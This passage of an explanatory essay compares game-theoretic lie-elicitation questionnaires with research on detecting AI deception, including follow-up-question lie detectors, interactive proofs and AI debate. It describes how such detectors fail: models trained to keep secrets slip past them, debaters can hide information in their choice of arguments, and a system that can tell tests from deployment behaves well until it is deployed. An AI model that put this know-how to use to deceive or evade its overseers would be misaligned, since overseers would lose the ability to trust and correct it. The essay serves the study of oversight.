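Suppose Rival 1 tells the designer "1" and Rival 2 says "4". If the true state were 1, Rival 2 would have claimed 4, as he did. If it were 4, Rival 1 would have claimed 2, not 1. So the state is 1, and Rival 1 gets the prize. The designer couldn't do this with one respondent, who would always find a state that qualifies him. Glazer and Rubinstein also show that, with two rivals who follow the 2012 lying procedure, the designer can settle any dispute of this kind, including those where no codex works on a single respondent.

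The method fails if the rivals understand it. When the true state is 1, Rival 2 can claim 3 instead of 4. The designer then hears "1" and "3", concludes that the state is 3, and gives Rival 2 the prize. Glazer and Rubinstein point out this weakness themselves. In comments on the July 2024 draft of the paper, now listed on his website as *Truth Elicitation in a Nonstrategic Environment*, Rubinstein says that they claim no applications and doubts that real people follow any of these procedures exactly. Also, an applicant for insurance or graduate school rarely has a rival who knows all the facts about him.

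### Honest mistakes

The 2014 model assumes that honest respondents never make mistakes, but real ones sometimes do, and a single careless answer can be enough for the designer to reject a qualified person. Glazer and Rubinstein do not calculate how often this would happen, but it follows from their definitions once we assume an error rate.

Suppose an honest respondent gets each answer wrong 2% of the time, independently. He completes the ten-question test without a slip 82% of the time, so the designer wrongly rejects almost one in five honest, qualified people. If the designer also accepts any response that differs from an accepted one by one answer, their pass rate rises to 98%. But the test then accepts 66 of the 1,024 possible responses instead of 6, and a rank-1 liar's chance of passing rises from 0.6% to 6.4%. Honest unqualified people would still need at least three slips in the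 right places to pass, which happens about once in 7,000 attempts.

Longer tests need to allow more mistakes, but they can do so with less risk of passing liars. With eight accepted profiles and 35 questions, an honest, qualified person gets every answer right only 49% of the time. Allowing up to three mistakes raises his chance of passing to 99.5%. It also raises the rank-1 liar's chance from 1 in 4.3 billion to about 1 in 600,000, which is still negligible.

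Tolerating one slip helps even against a rank-2 liar, who always passes the strict ten-question test. He relies on the fact that certain combinations of three answers never occur in accepted responses. With one slip allowed, every combination of three answers occurs in some accepted response, so he finds no rules and his chance of passing falls from 100% to 6.4%. This works only because the model's liar ignores any rule that has an exception. Honest people rarely slip, so the old rules would still hold for most of the responses the designer accepts in practice, and a liar who noticed strong tendencies could keep using them.

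## When the speaker is smarter than the tester

A liar could be cleverer than the 2014 model allows by noticing tendencies as well as strict rules. He could also see patterns of higher rank, work out from the questions whom the designer wants, or get hold of an accepted response and copy it. Any one of these last three abilities can defeat a questionnaire on its own.

### Patterns, meanings and copies

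In the model, speakers differ in ability only by rank. Hiding every pattern from a rank-d liar takes at least 2^(d+1) accepted profiles, so a million profiles are not enough against a liar above rank 18.

A computer can easily handle long rules, even those with 18 premises, which nobody can keep in mind at once. In a test with 20 questions, you can choose ten questions and answer them in about 189 million ways. A program would find every rule of rank 9 by checking which of these combinations never occur among the accepted responses. But it would need the accepted responses to do this, and could then simply copy one. A person who remembers the accepted responses only vaguely may see patterns in them without being able to copy one, but it is hard to imagine a machine with the same weakness.

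A liar who understands the questions may not need patterns. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a liar who can work out exactly which profiles the designer wants, but one who understands much less can still do well. Suppose a liar sees no patterns and doesn't know which profiles the designer wants, but understands the questions well enough to avoid contradicting himself. In the book questionnaire, only five of the eight responses are consistent, and the designer accepts four of them. This liar passes 4/5 of the time, compared with 1/2 for a rank-1 liar.

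The ten-question test does even worse against him. All unqualified people answer no to all ten questions, so there are only seven consistent responses. Six of them are accepted, which makes his chance of passing 6/7. Against this liar, the designer should ask questions that unqualified people would answer in many different ways, so that there are many consistent ways to fail. Asking directly about the three fields limits his chance to 1/2, which is better than asking about books.

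Copying a leaked response requires no understanding and works on a test of any length. Retries are nearly as dangerous for a short test. If a rank-1 liar may retake the ten-question test and never gives the same response twice, he passes after about 146 attempts on average. If the designer tolerates one slip, the average falls to 15. A person would probably give up or attract attention before the 146th attempt, but a program might not. The liar would need 3.8 billion attempts on average to pass the 35-question test.

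### What a weaker designer can still do

The designer can write a good test without being clever, because random questions work. In the earlier example with 30 accepted profiles and 20 questions, he tosses 600 coins and then checks 760 combinations of answers, four for each pair of questions. He can also draw a new questionnaire for every respondent, so that a leaked response to an old one helps a liar no more than a guess would.

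For every question, the designer must know how an honest respondent with each accepted profile would answer. Someone who knows nothing about law does not know which books an honest legal scholar would have read, and he cannot rely on the applicant to tell him. If the respondent knows the subject and the designer does not, the designer needs help from another expert he trusts.

Glazer and Rubinstein's questionnaire would be very hard to use on an advanced AI system. Suppose the designer wants to accept only systems with harmless aims. He would need to know how such a system would honestly answer each question, and it is unclear who could tell him. He would also have to guess the rank of a respondent whose reasoning he may be unable to follow.

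### Smarter agents in economic theory

The designer faces what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more than he does and wants something different. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used research on this problem to answer Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who feared that people would gradually lose control to the AI systems working for them. Hanson wrote that the literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". He pointed out that its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and that the principal's losses in them are typically modest. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run a kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse with a more capable pool of candidates.

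Critics replied that these models rarely make the agent smarter than the principal. If both are perfectly rational, the model cannot show what happens when one outthinks the other. The critics searched for models with a less rational principal and consulted specialists in contract theory, but found only two such models. Hanson holds that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied has to argue for that view.

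Smarter agents are more of a problem in "Complex Questionnaires", which had appeared five years earlier. Glazer and Rubinstein write that the less able a liar is, the lower his chance of passing the best questionnaire. This weakens Hanson's summary of the literature more than his conclusion, because the model measures only how often liars get in. It leaves out the harm they do afterwards and the good that capable, honest people do. Hanson's monarch might let in more liars from a smarter pool and still end up with a better-run kingdom.

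The model also doesn't provide what the critics were looking for, because in it the test designer understands the whole problem and the liar does not. Glazer and Rubinstein do not discuss AI, so applying their logic to AI means extending it. Alignment researchers do not seem to have taken up their paper.

### Follow-up questions for language models

AI researchers have also developed a questionnaire for catching lies. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted a language model's false answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. After a statement that might be a lie, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation to that point before each one. Of these questions, 24 were about lying, 10 were factual (such as whether Venezuela is in Asia), and 14 had no clear right answer (such as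 a request to pick yes or no at random).

A simple statistical classifier then turned the answers into a probability that the model had lied. The researchers had trained it to weight each answer using about 1,800 examples of lies and truths by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They measured how often the classifier rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

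| What they tested, without retraining the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on new topics | above 0.99 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Two other models, Alpaca and Vicuna, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Five versions of a small LLaMA model trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 in role-plays that gave it a reason to lie | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

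This method relies on a side effect of lying, which is that a model that has just lied tends to answer unrelated questions differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not fully understand why. The tester doesn't have to look for contradictions or know whether the suspicious statement is true, but he does need examples of lies, and he has to hope that the side effect also appears in other models and with other kinds of lies.

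Part of the side effect may be that a model told to lie once goes on lying. The classifier's output closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. In the role-plays, where a model had no reason to lie about Venezuela, yes-or-no answers to the factual questions alone gave a score of only 0.53, compared with 0.62 for the questions without a clear right answer.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried the method with 50 questions and trained a new classifier for each model. They scored each classifier by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest statements it cleared. The median score was 0.85 for models prompted to lie, but 0.50, the same as guessing, for models they had trained to keep a secret. One of these models assumed its user was a woman and used feminine forms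 when translating the user's sentences into French. When asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

Training does not fully explain the drop, because the method also did little better than chance when a model got the same secret about gender from a prompt instead of training. So the side effect seems to depend on the kind of lie.

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four tended to do better on the more capable models. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, by contrast, greater ability never hurts a liar. But Cooney and colleagues' comparison covered only prompted lies, which the detectors were best at catching.

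A classifier can also learn a difference unrelated to lying. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that examine a model's text for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of cases when the test mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the researchers controlled for the model.

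Measuring how well a deception detector works is hard because it requires examples correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an aim. They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be deceiving its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may likewise be producing a trained response, without aiming to mislead her.

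Prompts that tell a model to deceive have other problems. Google's Gemini, prompted to play a guard hiding a security breach from the president, replied with stage directions about its posture and voice, as if writing fiction. A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true. When Gemini was told it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, so it may not have been lying when it claimed to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues say many of these problems also affect tests of follow-up questioning.

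This casts doubt on both good and bad results. Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the problem by keeping only cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. But they acknowledge that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. Their test can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose. Glazer and Rubinstein avoid this problem because they stipulate who is lying in their theoretical model.

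### Checks that work on any liar

Other methods do not depend on the liar having limited abilities. Suppose a computer claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, M and N, and gives the result as P. Repeating the multiplication would take a long time, so the tester picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies N by the list, and multiplies M by the result. He then compares this with P times the list. If P is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so five checks with new random lists catch the error with probability at least 31/32. The computer's intelligence makes no difference, because it has to commit to P before the tester picks the lists.

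This is a simple example of an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the idea to an error-prone person questioning an AI system. The person accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks. The paper proves that the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level chosen in advance, even if the AI has unlimited computing power. The proof assumes known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

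As with questionnaires, adding checks also makes it harder for honest speakers to pass. If each round has a 98% chance of going as it should, the theorem guarantees that a true claim passes five rounds at least 90% of the time, but for twenty rounds the guarantee drops to about 67%.

Random checks do not always save work. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If the schedule breaks just one of 20 requirements, each check has only a 5% chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 59 random checks to get the risk of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 is less work. Random checks are useful when a false claim must contain errors in many places, or when a single check, like the one for tables, can detect an error anywhere.

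*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar condition into the rules of a debate between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Alice defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims. Bob either picks one of the smaller claims for her to defend next or shows that her argument depends too heavily on a few of them. When the claims are small enough, a human judges the last one.

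For example, Alice may claim that most papers in a field support some assumption, and say that two-thirds do. If at most half really do, she has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick a paper at random from the two-thirds she relies on and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misdescribed one, without knowing in advance which they are. If Alice had instead relied on 50 papers out of 99, a single misdescribed paper would overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules make her lose.

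If the claims need breaking down three times, Bob's chance of catching a lie in a single debate falls to 1/64, and 293 debates raise it to 99%. If every claim splits into 99 smaller ones, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. They assume that claims can be broken down in a way that does not depend too much on single errors, and they treat the human's judgments of the smallest claims as correct.

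The opponent can be essential. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), a single superintelligent adviser wants the human to be wrong and always succeeds in equilibrium, which the paper attributes to the lack of competition. Zhang and colleagues' model works without an opponent, but only because the human has checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim.

A debate can do harm even when its verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments and use that choice to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount may be tiny in each round but add up over a long debate. Lie detectors have a similar limitation. They assess only what a model asserts, as Anthropic points out, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

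Debate and interactive proofs also require claims that an outsider can check. An applicant's private interests and an AI system's aims cannot always be broken into such claims. Glazer and Rubinstein designed their questionnaire for this kind of private fact.

The designer of an AI system may be able to test its behaviour instead of asking about its aims. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a fully rational AI that cannot tell a test from real use. It shows that with enough tests, the designer can either screen out a misaligned system or make it behave as well as its incentives allow. If the AI can tell the difference, the tests are worthless because it behaves well until the designer deploys it.
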